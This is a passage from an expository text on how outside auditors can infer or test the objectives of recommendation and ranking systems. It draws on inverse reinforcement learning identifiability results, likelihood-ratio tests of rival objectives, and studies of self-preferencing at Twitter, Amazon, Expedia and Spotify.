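So far we have assumed that the auditor knows how the system turns its objective into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. Because people often act against their own interests, they modeled a person as a reward and a "planner", a procedure that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy. Any reward can then explain any behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior.

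Several other pairs fit equally well.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Does what the observer saw, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action actually taken, 0 for all others | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each action actually taken, 0 for all others | Picks the lowest immediate reward |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | The true planner, working toward the opposite of its reward |

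According to the last row, a feed that skillfully maximizes watch time behaves exactly like one that tries to minimize watch time but mistakes the worst choices for the best. The two feeds behave the same in every environment, so testing on new users or videos can't distinguish them.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behavior already contains the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three pairs, so these are always close to the simplest available. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs. They also conjectured that the explanation a sensible person would choose is more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias.

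Armstrong and Mindermann's proof seems to be less of a problem for commercial software than for people. Engineers have publicly described how a ranking stage works, and it puts the highest score first, so an auditor can rule out a feed that puts the lowest score first. But she relies on documents to do so, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that the missing assumption has to come from outside the behavior.

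If Tern, the hypothetical video service, keeps showing clips that its viewers rate poorly, it may be optimizing for watch time more than ratings, or it may be predicting ratings badly. An auditor could compare new accounts with old ones to see which explanation is more likely. Poor prediction is more likely if the clips suit people better as the system collects data about them, while a different objective is more likely if the clips are no better after a year. This comparison assumes that more data leads to better predictions, which the auditor cannot confirm from behavior alone.

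### Watching the same objective under different conditions

Cao and colleagues proved that an auditor who knows how a system makes its choices can determine its reward, up to an added constant, by observing it pursue that reward under two different discount factors or in two environments that differ enough.

Suppose that in a second country unfamiliar videos hold people just as well as familiar ones. Showing a familiar video there brings no extra future benefit, so how often a company shows one depends only on immediate reward. The three companies in the table, which were indistinguishable before, would show familiar videos 80, 50 and 21 percent of the time. An auditor who saw 50 percent could calculate that V(absorbed) = 5.13 and fill in the rest of that company's row. She could also partially check her assumptions, because absorbed and restless users each give an estimate of V(absorbed).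 If the estimates disagree, no single reward explains the behavior in both countries, and the company may be using different weights in each.

The countries must differ enough in how much familiar videos raise the chance of absorption. If the increase were 0.3 in the first country and 0.27 in the second, the three shares would be 80, 78 and 75 percent, and a small sampling error would lead the auditor to the wrong company. The feed must also have adapted to local users. If engineers trained it in the first country and used it unchanged in the second, it would still show 80 percent familiar videos, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the company values them for their own sake.

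Varying the discount factor is harder for an outsider, because companies seldom announce how far ahead their systems plan. A known end date may work instead. Cao and colleagues showed that an observer can often recover the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the process stops at a fixed time, the value of the final state is known, and the available actions lead to varied enough paths. For example, on the last day of a free trial that cannot be renewed, a system has no future sessions with that customer to protect, so its choices reflect immediate reward. Comparing that day with earlier ones shows what the system had been doing to gain reward later. The method fails if the system ignores the end date or if its real aim is to sell a subscription afterwards.

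### When the ambiguity does not matter

An auditor rarely needs to know the whole objective. Skalse and colleagues separate the question of which rewards fit the data from the question of whether those rewards imply different answers to what the auditor wants to know. If they all imply the same answer, the auditor can report it without knowing which reward is the true one.

Some useful questions pass this test. Suppose a regulator wants to know how much a rule limiting familiar videos to half of the feed would hurt the company by its own measure. The three rows of the table describe very different companies, but each gives the same loss of 4.16 points in discounted total, excluding the variety bonus, because the additions from V cancel over time, as in potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a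 general version for two standard models of noisy choice: all rewards that fit the behavior rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. A system that always takes the best action reveals less, because the rewards that fit its behavior agree on the best policy but usually disagree about the order of the rest.

Predictions about changed conditions are much less reliable. If creators learned to make unfamiliar videos as gripping as familiar ones, the forecast would again be 80, 50 or 21 percent depending on the row, and the auditor could not use the original data to choose among them. Skalse and Abate proved that, for the standard models, after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some reward fits the old behavior perfectly but leads to the wrong policy in the new environment. Changing the discount factor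 has the same effect in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

These worst-case results show that a misleading reward exists, but not that an analyst is likely to pick it. Rawat and Rust cite work by economists showing that some predictions about new conditions hold for every reward that fits the observed behavior. An auditor can often check this directly by computing her forecast under several of these rewards, as in the table, and keeping only the conclusions they all support.

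### Wrong assumptions about how the system chooses

All the positive results assume that the analyst has the right model of how the system makes decisions. Skalse and Abate asked how large an error results if she doesn't. If she assumes perfect optimization, any departure from it can make the inferred reward badly wrong. With the noisy models, she can be wrong about the amount of noise, because that only rescales the reward. But with any of these models, even a tiny mistake about the discount factor or how users respond will make the inferred reward badly wrong for some true rewards.

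The two-state feed suggests that the typical case is milder. If the auditor assumes that only the user's state matters, she infers that an absorbed user is worth 4.21 points more than a restless one. She would have got 4.27 with γ = 0.89, but 8.32, nearly twice as much, with γ = 0.5, and she cannot tell from the feed's behavior which is right. The calculation is stable for small errors only because she has excluded all rewards that depend on the video, and she cannot test that assumption from behavior either. Skalse and Abate note that one of their negative results, on small errors in the observed policy, relies on rewards very close to zero, which few real systems are likely to have. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human behavior caused large errors, but a better model reduced them.

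Discounting may also follow a different pattern. With a constant γ, each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion, but *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies systems and people that discount differently. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the benefits have a reward of 30. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it does not. Someone who fails to foresee this change of mind joins and then goes home without exercising. An analyst who assumed constant discounting would have to conclude that this person finds it rewarding to join a gym and not use it.

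When a system doesn't discount the future at a constant rate, rewards that explain its behavior equally well can recommend different policies under constant discounting. This has been proved for almost any environment in which episodes eventually end. The proof's definition of non-constant discounting includes "bounded planning", which gives full weight to everything up to a cutoff and none to anything later. A company that judges each change to its feed by a two-week test does much the same. An auditor who models the company's decisions with a constant discount factor may conclude that it dislikes slow-building videos, when the decisions only reflect the short test. The company could reverse those decisions by running its tests for three months, even if it kept measuring the same thing.

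## Can an auditor test candidate objectives instead?

An auditor who cannot infer a system's objective from its behavior can instead test which of several candidate objectives fits the behavior best and which ones the behavior refutes. Each candidate has to be precise enough to predict what the system will do. "The feed ranks videos by expected minutes watched" is precise enough, but "the feed is designed to hook people" is not until someone specifies which videos such a feed would put first.

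Testing candidate objectives is easier than inferring an unknown one because the auditor only has to work out what a handful of objectives would lead the system to do. The auditor still can't distinguish between objectives that produce identical behavior. But when a company and its critics disagree about an objective, their versions would usually lead to different behavior in some situations.

### The procedure

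1. State the rivals precisely enough that each gives a probability for every result the auditor might observe. This includes saying how often her own measurements will be wrong.
2. Find situations in which the rivals predict different behavior.
3. Fix the sample, the exclusions and the calculations in advance, preferably in a public registry. Someone who chooses them after seeing the data can often find a comparison that her favorite wins.
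4. Collect the data.
5. Calculate how probable each rival made the actual results. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio.
6. Check whether even the winner would ordinarily produce results like these.

In February, Tern, the invented video service, ranked videos by a formula that combined predicted minutes with viewers' opinions. An auditor who does not know the formula has two hypotheses. Hypothesis E, for engagement, is that Tern ranks videos by predicted minutes. Hypothesis S, for satisfaction, is that it ranks them by how likely the viewer is to call them worth their time. She picks 50 pairs in which one video looks likely to be watched longer and the other looks likely to be better liked, because E and S predict different rankings only for such pairs.

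Her estimates of watchability are good but imperfect, so under E she expects the more watchable video to rank first 80 percent of the time. Her small survey is a less accurate guide to what Tern's models predict, so under S she expects the better-liked video to rank first only 60 percent of the time, and the more watchable one 40 percent.

The more watchable video ranks first in 35 of the 50 pairs. Each of those pairs multiplies the odds in favor of E by 0.8/0.4, and each of the other 15 multiplies them by 0.2/0.6:

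(0.8/0.4)³⁵ × (0.2/0.6)¹⁵ ≈ 2,400.

Someone who had thought S a hundred times more likely than E should now think E 24 times more likely than S.

The last step is less flattering to E. If E were true, the auditor would expect about 40 pairs to go its way, and would see 35 or fewer only about 6 percent of the time. That is a strain, though not a refutation. (S is in far worse trouble, because it would produce 35 or more about once in 60,000 tries.) A third hypothesis, that Tern blends the two measures, predicts 70 percent and fits about four times better than E:

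(0.7/0.8)³⁵ × (0.3/0.2)¹⁵ ≈ 4.1.

A ratio of four is weak evidence, especially if the auditor thought of the blend only after counting. No fixed rate could fit her data better than the 70 percent she observed, so she should test the blend on new pairs. If the same proportion held in 500 pairs, the evidence would favor the blend over E by more than a million to one. E would then be plainly false, even though it would still fit far better than S.

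The figure of 2,400 also depends on assumptions that have little to do with Tern. If the survey were worthless, S would predict 50 percent instead of 40, and the ratio would fall to 15. The calculation treats the pairs as independent. If they came from ten accounts, with five pairs each, and all the pairs in an account always favored the same objective, the auditor would effectively have ten observations, seven of them favoring E, and a ratio of about 5. This is one reason to spread an audit over many accounts.

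### Twitter's ranking against two alternatives

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) comes close to such a test on a real feed. It compares Twitter's ranking with chronological order and with a ranking based on what users said they wanted.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who completed the study 1,730 times. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for each participant, and covered the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed at the same moment. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both lists.

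Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two lists mixed together. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed, and how it made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and how it affected their view of people on the left and right. Milli and colleagues had preregistered five hypotheses, four open questions and their analysis. They stopped at about 1,700 pairs of timelines instead of the planned 2,000 because they ran out of money.

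| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' own anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

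These results count against the hypothesis that Twitter ranked tweets by what users would say they wanted. Chronological order ignores a user's tastes beyond the choice of whom to follow, yet users barely preferred Twitter's ranking overall, and for political tweets they preferred chronological order. Twitter's algorithm was evidently good at something else, since the company's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the platform.

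The results don't refute the hypothesis outright, because a feed that aimed at users' stated wishes but predicted them badly might have done no better. The political comparison has a further weakness, because a feed could lower the average rating of its political tweets by adding ones that users wanted only mildly, and still improve overall.

The study also did not test whether Twitter maximized engagement. Milli and colleagues relied on the company's published description for that, and did not work out which tweets an engagement-maximizing feed would have chosen. They did derive one prediction from a company goal. They reasoned that platforms keep changes that bring users back, and that pleasant feelings should bring users back, so the algorithm should leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers reported more of all four emotions. The failed prediction shows that some part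 of the reasoning was wrong, but not which part. Perhaps Twitter was not selecting for return visits, or perhaps unpleasant feelings don't keep people away.

For the third ranking, the researchers kept the ten highest-rated of the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated. This exploratory timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. The ranking is unrealistically good as a rival hypothesis about Twitter, because it uses ratings that a platform would have to predict. It also had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had already picked about half of them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, so the exact figures are less certain for the platform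 as a whole.

A newer audit of X, formerly Twitter, gives some evidence of which kind of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recorded the feeds of 715 Americans in 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to express the users' own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the values that the algorithm favored had a slight negative correlation with the users' own, at −0.15.

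Participants' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies barely did, and for Democrats the relationship between replies and values was slightly negative. A feed optimized for likes should therefore favor values its users share, while one optimized for replies might not. The result tentatively favors replies as the feed's objective, but the data on participants' own behavior covered only 961 engagements by 149 people, and replies are rare. Epstein and colleagues say that their explanation still needs a causal test.

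### Rivals that look alike

E and S were easy to tell apart because their predictions differed so much. If E were true, about 23 pairs would typically be enough to reach odds of 2,400 to 1. If the rivals predicted 80 and 76 percent, the auditor would need about 1,700 pairs to reach the same odds. A test has low power when it would probably miss a real difference, and audits of objectives may often have this problem.

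Greminger (2021), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, studied hotel searches on Expedia from 2012 and 2013. In about 30 percent of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order, so the effect of a hotel's position can be separated from its popularity. Greminger used 11,467 of these searches to estimate a model of how people scroll, click and book, then simulated other rankings with it. One ranking method came close to the best result for both consumer welfare and the number of transactions, so Greminger used a single ranking for both. Greminger used a second ranking to increase revenue, assuming that the platform earns a fixed percentage of each booking.

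| Change compared with random order | Expedia's own ranking | Ranking for welfare and transactions | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Transactions | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
| Consumer welfare, per customer who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |

Every ranking in the table improves all three outcomes. The ranking built for revenue gives customers more than 70 percent of the gain they get from the ranking built for their benefit, so an auditor who finds that a hotel site's ranking helps customers learns little about whether the site was trying to help them. The objectives overlap because appealing hotels gain the most bookings when they move up the list. Filling the top places with expensive hotels that few people want would lose more revenue through fewer bookings than it gained through higher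 prices.

The average price of a booking distinguishes the two simulated rankings better, so an auditor choosing what to measure should start there. But it would not settle what Expedia was maximizing. Expedia's own ranking slightly lowered the average price and slightly improved the other outcomes, so Expedia could have been pursuing either objective poorly or pursuing something else.

How similar the rival objectives look also depends on how the auditor models customers. Greminger cites two earlier studies of the same data that found larger conflicts between objectives, including one in which a revenue-maximizing ranking substantially reduced consumer welfare. Those studies assumed that people know what is on the whole list from the start, while in Greminger's model they discover hotels by scrolling. The scrolling model better reproduces how bookings fall with position, but the older kind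 of model fits clicks better. So an auditor could be right about the platform's objective and still predict the wrong ranking because her model of its customers is wrong.

### Rejecting a whole family of objectives

Objectives with an adjustable number in them are harder to refute. Suppose a marketplace claims to maximize

its own receipts + θ × consumer surplus,

where consumer surplus is what buyers gain beyond what they pay, and θ is the weight the marketplace gives it. A critic who rules out one value of θ will hear that the true value is another.

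Li, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets*, derive a prediction that holds for every θ from zero up. In their model, a product's recommendation score is

exp(k × quality − β × price) × (effect of the seller's advertising),

so k is the reward for quality and β the reward for a low price. The platform's receipts are advertising payments plus a fixed share of each sale. They prove that no optimal rule with finite weights has both k and β above zero. If an auditor found that better quality and a lower price each moved a product up, the marketplace could not be maximizing this objective for any θ, provided that the model described its market.

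The proof starts from a rule that rewards both low prices and quality, and shows that a small change makes it more profitable. If the platform slightly weakens the reward for low prices, every seller raises its price. The platform then adjusts the reward for quality until buyers find it as worthwhile to keep searching as before. This shifts purchases toward the better products, which cost at least as much as the others. Buyers end up with the same surplus but pay a higher average price, so commissions rise, and advertising payments do not fall. The platform could therefore have earned more than it did under the original rule without reducing buyers' surplus, however much it cared about them.

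The assumptions are demanding:

- There are many small sellers, with only two levels of quality and the same production cost.
- All buyers value quality equally. They differ in how well a product suits them, which they learn by inspecting it, and after the first inspection each one costs them something.
- The same distribution describes how well products of either quality suit buyers. It has a shape such that, as a price rises, a further increase never drives away a smaller share of the remaining buyers.
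- Advertising works equally well for all sellers, who adjust both their advertising and their prices to the rule.
- Buyers do search beyond the first product, and the market responds to a small change in the rule in only one way.
- No seller is on the verge of leaving, and no other platform competes for buyers or sellers.

Li and colleagues mention that Amazon lists price, delivery speed and satisfaction after purchase among its search signals, so it appears to reward both low prices and quality. Amazon's market has rival platforms and far more than two levels of quality, so it would be rash to conclude that the company overlooked an easy profit. When a test rejects an objective, at least one of the objective and the assumptions must be wrong, so the strength of the evidence against the objective depends on how well an auditor can defend the assumptions. Regret tests of pricing algorithms,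 which check whether a different choice would have earned the seller more, rely on similar reasoning.

### Testing a rule without inferring an objective

A regulator may care what a feed shows people without needing to know why. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes comparing each user's feed with a baseline feed of content the user has agreed to see, such as recent posts from accounts they follow. The two feeds may contain different posts, but they must be similar enough that the user would make similar decisions after reading either.

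The auditor submits the details of a user, who can be invented, and receives m posts from the platform's algorithm and m from the baseline. She fits the same statistical model to each set, which gives two lists of estimates, a and b. The platform fails if

(a − b)ᵀ I (a − b) ≥ (2/m) × χ²,

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one post reveals about the quantities in the model, and χ² is a cutoff from a standard statistical table, set by the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept. She calculates I once from each set of estimates, and a single failure for any user fails the platform.

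Suppose the auditor places posts on a scale from left-wing to right-wing and estimates the average and spread of each feed. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the test's cutoff is 9.21. If both feeds have a standard deviation of 1 and contain 30 posts, the platform fails when their averages differ by 0.78 or more. With 300 posts in each feed, a difference of 0.25 is enough to fail. A short feed can therefore differ somewhat from its baseline and still pass, so passing is weak evidence that the two are alike. The test is also more lenient when the posts are more varied, which Cen and colleagues consider an advantage because it gives platforms a reason to avoid echo chambers.

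The calculation doesn't involve an objective. The audit needs only black-box access, though the platform has to supply the baseline algorithm as well as its own. Cen and colleagues show that, under some conditions, a platform can earn as much from feeds that pass the audit as it could without the rule, so a platform that maximizes revenue and one that maximizes satisfaction might both comply. If a platform fails, the auditor knows that its feed departs from the baseline but still has to find out why.

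The choice of baseline is open to dispute too. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so even a chronological feed partly reflects its past choices. The test may also be too sensitive. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) criticizes the earlier work by Cen and Shah from which this procedure derives for protecting a hypothetical "most gullible" user. If no real user is that easily swayed, the auditor will raise too many false alarms.

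### When the true objective is not on the list

Testing candidate objectives works only as well as the list of candidates. If Tern's auditor had tested only E and S, she would have reported the wrong objective, with odds of 2,400 to 1 in its favor. More pairs would have made her more confident in it, because a likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses she supplies and tends to favor whichever is closest to the truth.

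This objection is weaker against refutations. The observed result was very improbable under S, and adding candidates would not change that, although a mistake about the accuracy of her survey could. A refutation is sometimes all an auditor needs. If Tern had told the public that it ranked videos purely by satisfaction, evidence against S would count against that statement, even if nobody outside the company could identify the real formula.

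She can also estimate how much her best candidate, E, leaves out by training a general prediction model, with no theory of what Tern optimizes, on half of her data and testing it on the other half. If the model predicts much better than E, Tern is responding to something that E omits, and the pairs where the two disagree may show what it is. If it does no better, E probably captures most of what her recorded measures can predict, though Tern may also use information she never recorded.

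A forecast about new conditions is a harder test. Before Tern opens in another country, the auditor could write down what E, S and the blend each predict there, choosing videos for which minutes and opinions diverge more than at home. This might distinguish candidates that had been nearly tied. If all the candidates failed, she would know that her list was incomplete or that Tern had changed its formula for the new market.

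## What do product rankings reveal about a marketplace's priorities?

Revealed-preference analysis assumes that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another likes the one she bought at least as much. Economists use it to test whether a record of purchases could come from someone pursuing a single objective, and two weeks of purchases can be enough to show that it could not.

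| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | €2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | €10 | €8 |
| 2 | €2 | €1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | €10 | €8 |

In each week she could have bought the other week's basket and kept €2. Her choice in week 1 implies that she prefers the basket with more bread, and her choice in week 2 implies the opposite. If more food is always better for her, no fixed objective can explain both choices.

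The general condition is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Suppose a chain of choices leads from basket A to basket B, with each basket in the chain bought when the next was affordable. Then the shopper must never have bought B at prices that made A strictly cheaper. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies this condition if and only if some objective that always values more makes every purchase the best one affordable. His proof constructs such an objective from any numbers U (the satisfaction from each basket) and λ (the value of an extra euro, always positive) that satisfy

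U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at the prices of week t − cost of basket t at those prices)

for every pair of weeks s and t.

A record that passes usually allows a range of such numbers, so passing shows that some objective fits but not which one. If the shopper had bought six apples and two loaves in week 1, and two apples and six loaves in week 2, neither basket would have been affordable in the other week. She would have passed, but an observer couldn't tell which basket she preferred.

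A marketplace allocates places near the top of a page rather than money. To apply Afriat's test, an auditor would have to know how every possible ordering would have affected buyers and sellers, and even a perfect pass would show only that the marketplace's choices were consistent. Economists who study rankings therefore usually assume a form for the objective and estimate its weights.

### Estimating the weights on buyers, sellers and the platform

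Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, built such a model. It begins with the buyers. Each product j has an appeal δ_j, which covers everything about it that buyers care about, including its price, but not its position on the page. A worse position r_j lowers the chance of a sale by an amount that depends on γ, a negative number. Random differences in taste then give the standard logit formula for the share of people who buy product j:

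share_j = exp(δ_j + γr_j) / (1 + Σ exp(δ_k + γr_k)),

where the sum runs over all products on the page and the 1 stands for buying nothing.

Sorting by appeal gives buyers the largest total benefit, because it puts the products they like most where they are easiest to find. Sorting by price × exp(δ), or equivalently by ln(price) + δ, comes very close to the largest total revenue for sellers, if an extra sale costs them nothing. Reimers and Waldfogel combine these aims and add a bonus for the platform's own products:

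score_j = κ₁ ln(price_j) + κ₂ δ_j + ψ × (1 if the platform owns product j, otherwise 0).

If κ₁ is zero, the platform ranks purely for buyers, and if κ₁ equals κ₂, it ranks for revenue. In between, it trades buyers' interests against sellers' as efficiently as the model allows. Reimers and Waldfogel call a nonzero ψ bias, because it leaves buyers and sellers worse off in a way that no choice of κ₁ and κ₂ would. A profit motive alone can produce this bias, since a platform that keeps a larger share of the price on its own products, and ranks by its own income, will place them higher than either group would want.

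Three invented ebooks show how the weights affect the order.

| Ebook | Price | Appeal δ | Score for buyers only | Score for revenue | Score with κ₁ = 0.2, κ₂ = 1 | Same, with ψ = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | $2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Biography | $4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.99 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Platform's own thriller | $2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 1.30 |

The novel ranks first on the buyers' score, the biography ranks first on revenue, and the thriller ranks first only when the platform adds its bonus. An auditor can use the order to infer limits on κ₁ and κ₂. If the novel ranks above the biography, κ₁ must be less than 0.58 times κ₂. Comparing many such pairs narrows the range of possible values, just as comparing pairs of videos bounded the value of a like in inverse reinforcement learning. Reimers and Waldfogel used a statistical version of this method that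 allows for noise. It treats each list as a series of choices, in which the platform picks the top product from all of them, then the next from those that remain, and so on.

### Why the effect of rank has to be known

The auditor can't observe a product's appeal directly. She sees its sales, which depend on both appeal and position, so she has to know how many sales the position itself produced. Comparing sales at the top and bottom of the page overstates the effect of position, because a competent platform puts appealing products at the top.

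An analyst who credits too much of a product's sales to its high position will underestimate its appeal and conclude that it did not deserve its rank. If the platform's own products tend to rank high, she will wrongly conclude that the platform favors them.

Expedia's randomly ordered hotel searches, which Greminger also used, offer the cleanest way to separate the effect of rank from the quality of the hotels. Reimers and Waldfogel compared 121,545 of these searches with 277,797 ordinary ones. Each step down the page was associated with a drop in a hotel's measured utility of 0.129 in the ordinary searches and 0.080 in the random ones. More than a third of the apparent effect of rank in ordinary searches therefore came from better hotels being placed higher.

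Amazon's ebooks were not shown in random order, so Reimers and Waldfogel compared the sales of 564 titles that appeared on Amazon's promotion page more than once, looking at how each title sold at its different positions. They estimate that the top position brings about 3.7 times the sales of the 50th, or 4.9 times if differences in the titles' appeal are ignored. The 3.7 estimate is imprecise, and it assumes that a title's own popularity did not change between appearances.

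### Two simpler tests for favoritism

Most studies use one of two simpler tests instead of the full model. The feature test, which economists call conditioning on observables, checks whether the platform's products rank higher than other products with the same observable features, such as price, ratings and delivery speed. The sales test, or outcome-based test, compares the sales of products at the same rank. If the platform's own products sell less than the others, the platform has probably ranked them too high.

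The feature test needs only public information, but it fails if the platform's products appeal to buyers in ways the auditor hasn't recorded. The sales test avoids that problem because sales reflect everything buyers care about, but outsiders seldom have sales figures. The sales test also works only if rank affects all products' sales in the same way.

Reimers and Waldfogel compared the tests on simulated markets with 50 products each. The simulated platform ranked products by expected sales, based on two qualities, only one of which the auditor could see. It also gave its own products a bonus or penalty of known size. The feature test correctly identified favoritism, its opposite, or neither in 78 percent of cases, and the sales test did so in 98 percent. When there was no bias, the feature test was correct only 13 percent of the time. In one pair of cases, the platform's own products had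 an average rank of 14 both when it favored them strongly and when it treated them fairly but they had more of the hidden quality. Even unlimited data on ranks and visible features could not distinguish those two cases.

These percentages depend on the scenarios chosen. The sales test also used perfect sales data in the simulation, but real sales data caused problems in the study of Amazon's ebooks.

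### Amazon's Kindle Daily Deal

Every day Amazon promotes about 50 discounted ebooks on its Kindle Daily Deal page, including some from its own publishing arm. Reimers and Waldfogel collected 76 of these lists between April and July 2022, along with a data company's estimates of each title's sales. Amazon's titles ranked higher on average than other publishers' titles (17.5 versus 26.5), although they sold less than half as many copies.

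All three methods found that Amazon favored its own titles, but they disagreed about how much.

| Method | Estimated advantage for Amazon's titles |
|---|---|
| Feature test | 5.2 positions |
| Full model | 23.6 positions (average rank of 17.5, against 41.1 with ψ set to zero) |
| Sales test | 42.9 positions |

The largest figure, 42.9, is the least reliable. Reimers and Waldfogel describe it as a number of positions in one place and as a multiple of the rank in another, and either would move nearly every Amazon title to the bottom of a list of 50. The figure is so large because appeal declines only slowly down the list. Amazon's titles sold about half as many copies as other titles at the same rank, and few positions were low enough to match such weak sales. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the bias better than its size.

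With the bonus set to zero in the model, the ranking achieves 98.9 percent of the highest possible consumer surplus and 90.2 percent of the highest possible revenue. The estimated weight on price is about a fifth of the weight on appeal, so apart from the bonus, Amazon ranked these books mostly as a buyer would want. The actual ranking gave buyers 3.3 percent less surplus and sellers 5.3 percent less revenue than the ranking without the bonus.

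These weights describe an implied objective. A company that wanted its customers to return but did not care about their welfare might rank books in much the same way.

The estimated bonus may also reflect errors in the data rather than bias. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, lets members borrow nearly all of Amazon's own titles but only some of the others, and Reimers and Waldfogel warn that their data may not separate loans from purchases properly. If the figures miss many loans, Amazon's titles are more popular than they seem. The apparent bias in the sales test would disappear if true demand for those titles were about twice what the data record. If the figures count loans as purchases, they could instead hide some of the bias.

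The bonus could arise without any intent to favor Amazon's titles. In the model, it is worth 0.66 units of appeal, almost exactly offsetting the 0.67 units by which Amazon's titles appealed less to buyers than comparable ones. A ranking rule that did not account for this difference would produce the same result. That explanation fits less well with the feature test, in which Amazon's titles ranked about five positions higher than similar books.

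### Expedia and Spotify

The same methods agree much better on Expedia. It owns no hotels, so Reimers and Waldfogel instead tested whether it treated hotel chains differently from independent hotels. All three methods found that it ranked chains slightly too low, by about 0.6 to 2 positions. Without that bias, its ranking achieves 97.6 percent of the highest possible consumer surplus and 87.8 percent of the highest possible revenue. The weight on price was about two-thirds of the weight on appeal, a higher ratio than on the Kindle page, so under the model Expedia seems to have cared relatively more about revenue.

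Two tests for bias in Spotify's playlists gave opposite results. The major record labels own part of Spotify, and critics suspected it of favoring their songs. Reimers and Waldfogel examined the top 20 places on its New Music Friday playlists in 26 countries in 2017. Major-label songs ranked 1.2 positions higher than other songs with similar features, such as tempo, danceability and the artist's earlier streams, which suggests that Spotify favored them. But major-label songs also drew over 40 percent more streams than other songs at the same rank, which suggests that Spotify ranked them about four positions too low.

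The sales test is more convincing here, because a list of musical features leaves out much of what makes a song popular. But Spotify published streams only for each country's 200 most popular songs, so Reimers and Waldfogel had to fill in a figure for most of the songs. Major labels also advertise, which can raise a song's streams wherever it stands on a playlist. Those extra streams are a reason to rank the song higher if the playlist is meant to reflect what people will play, but not if it is meant to reflect what they would like without the advertising.

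Reimers and Waldfogel say their welfare results illustrate the method more than they reveal real bias. The disagreements between methods support that caution. For example, an auditor who had run only the feature test on Spotify would have accused it of the wrong kind of bias.

### Opposite verdicts on Amazon search

Researchers also disagree about Amazon's main search results, which matter far more commercially than a page of discounted ebooks. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) paid American shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw. In 3,019 searches by 184 people, products from Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, appeared 6.2 positions higher than other products in the same search. After adjusting for price, ratings, delivery and relevance to the search terms, they were still 3.8 positions higher, more than half the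 boost associated with a paid advertisement. Farronato and colleagues note that click and purchase rates, which they could not see, might justify the difference.

*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023) found almost no evidence that Amazon favored itself in its search results. The study covered Amazon's German, French and British sites from May 2020 to January 2021. It measured each product's visibility across a million search terms, giving more weight to popular searches and to positions that people tend to click.

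Several sellers often offer an identical item on Amazon, which picks one of them as the default. Jürgensmeier and Skiera followed the same products over time to check whether an item became more visible when Amazon itself was the default seller. This is a strong design because the product's own qualities can't explain a change in its visibility. The increase was statistically significant in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, where it was 4.9 percent. Eight tests at the usual threshold have roughly a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm. For bestsellers in all three countries combined, the estimated increase was 1.6 percent, and the margin of error excludes an increase of more than about 8 percent.

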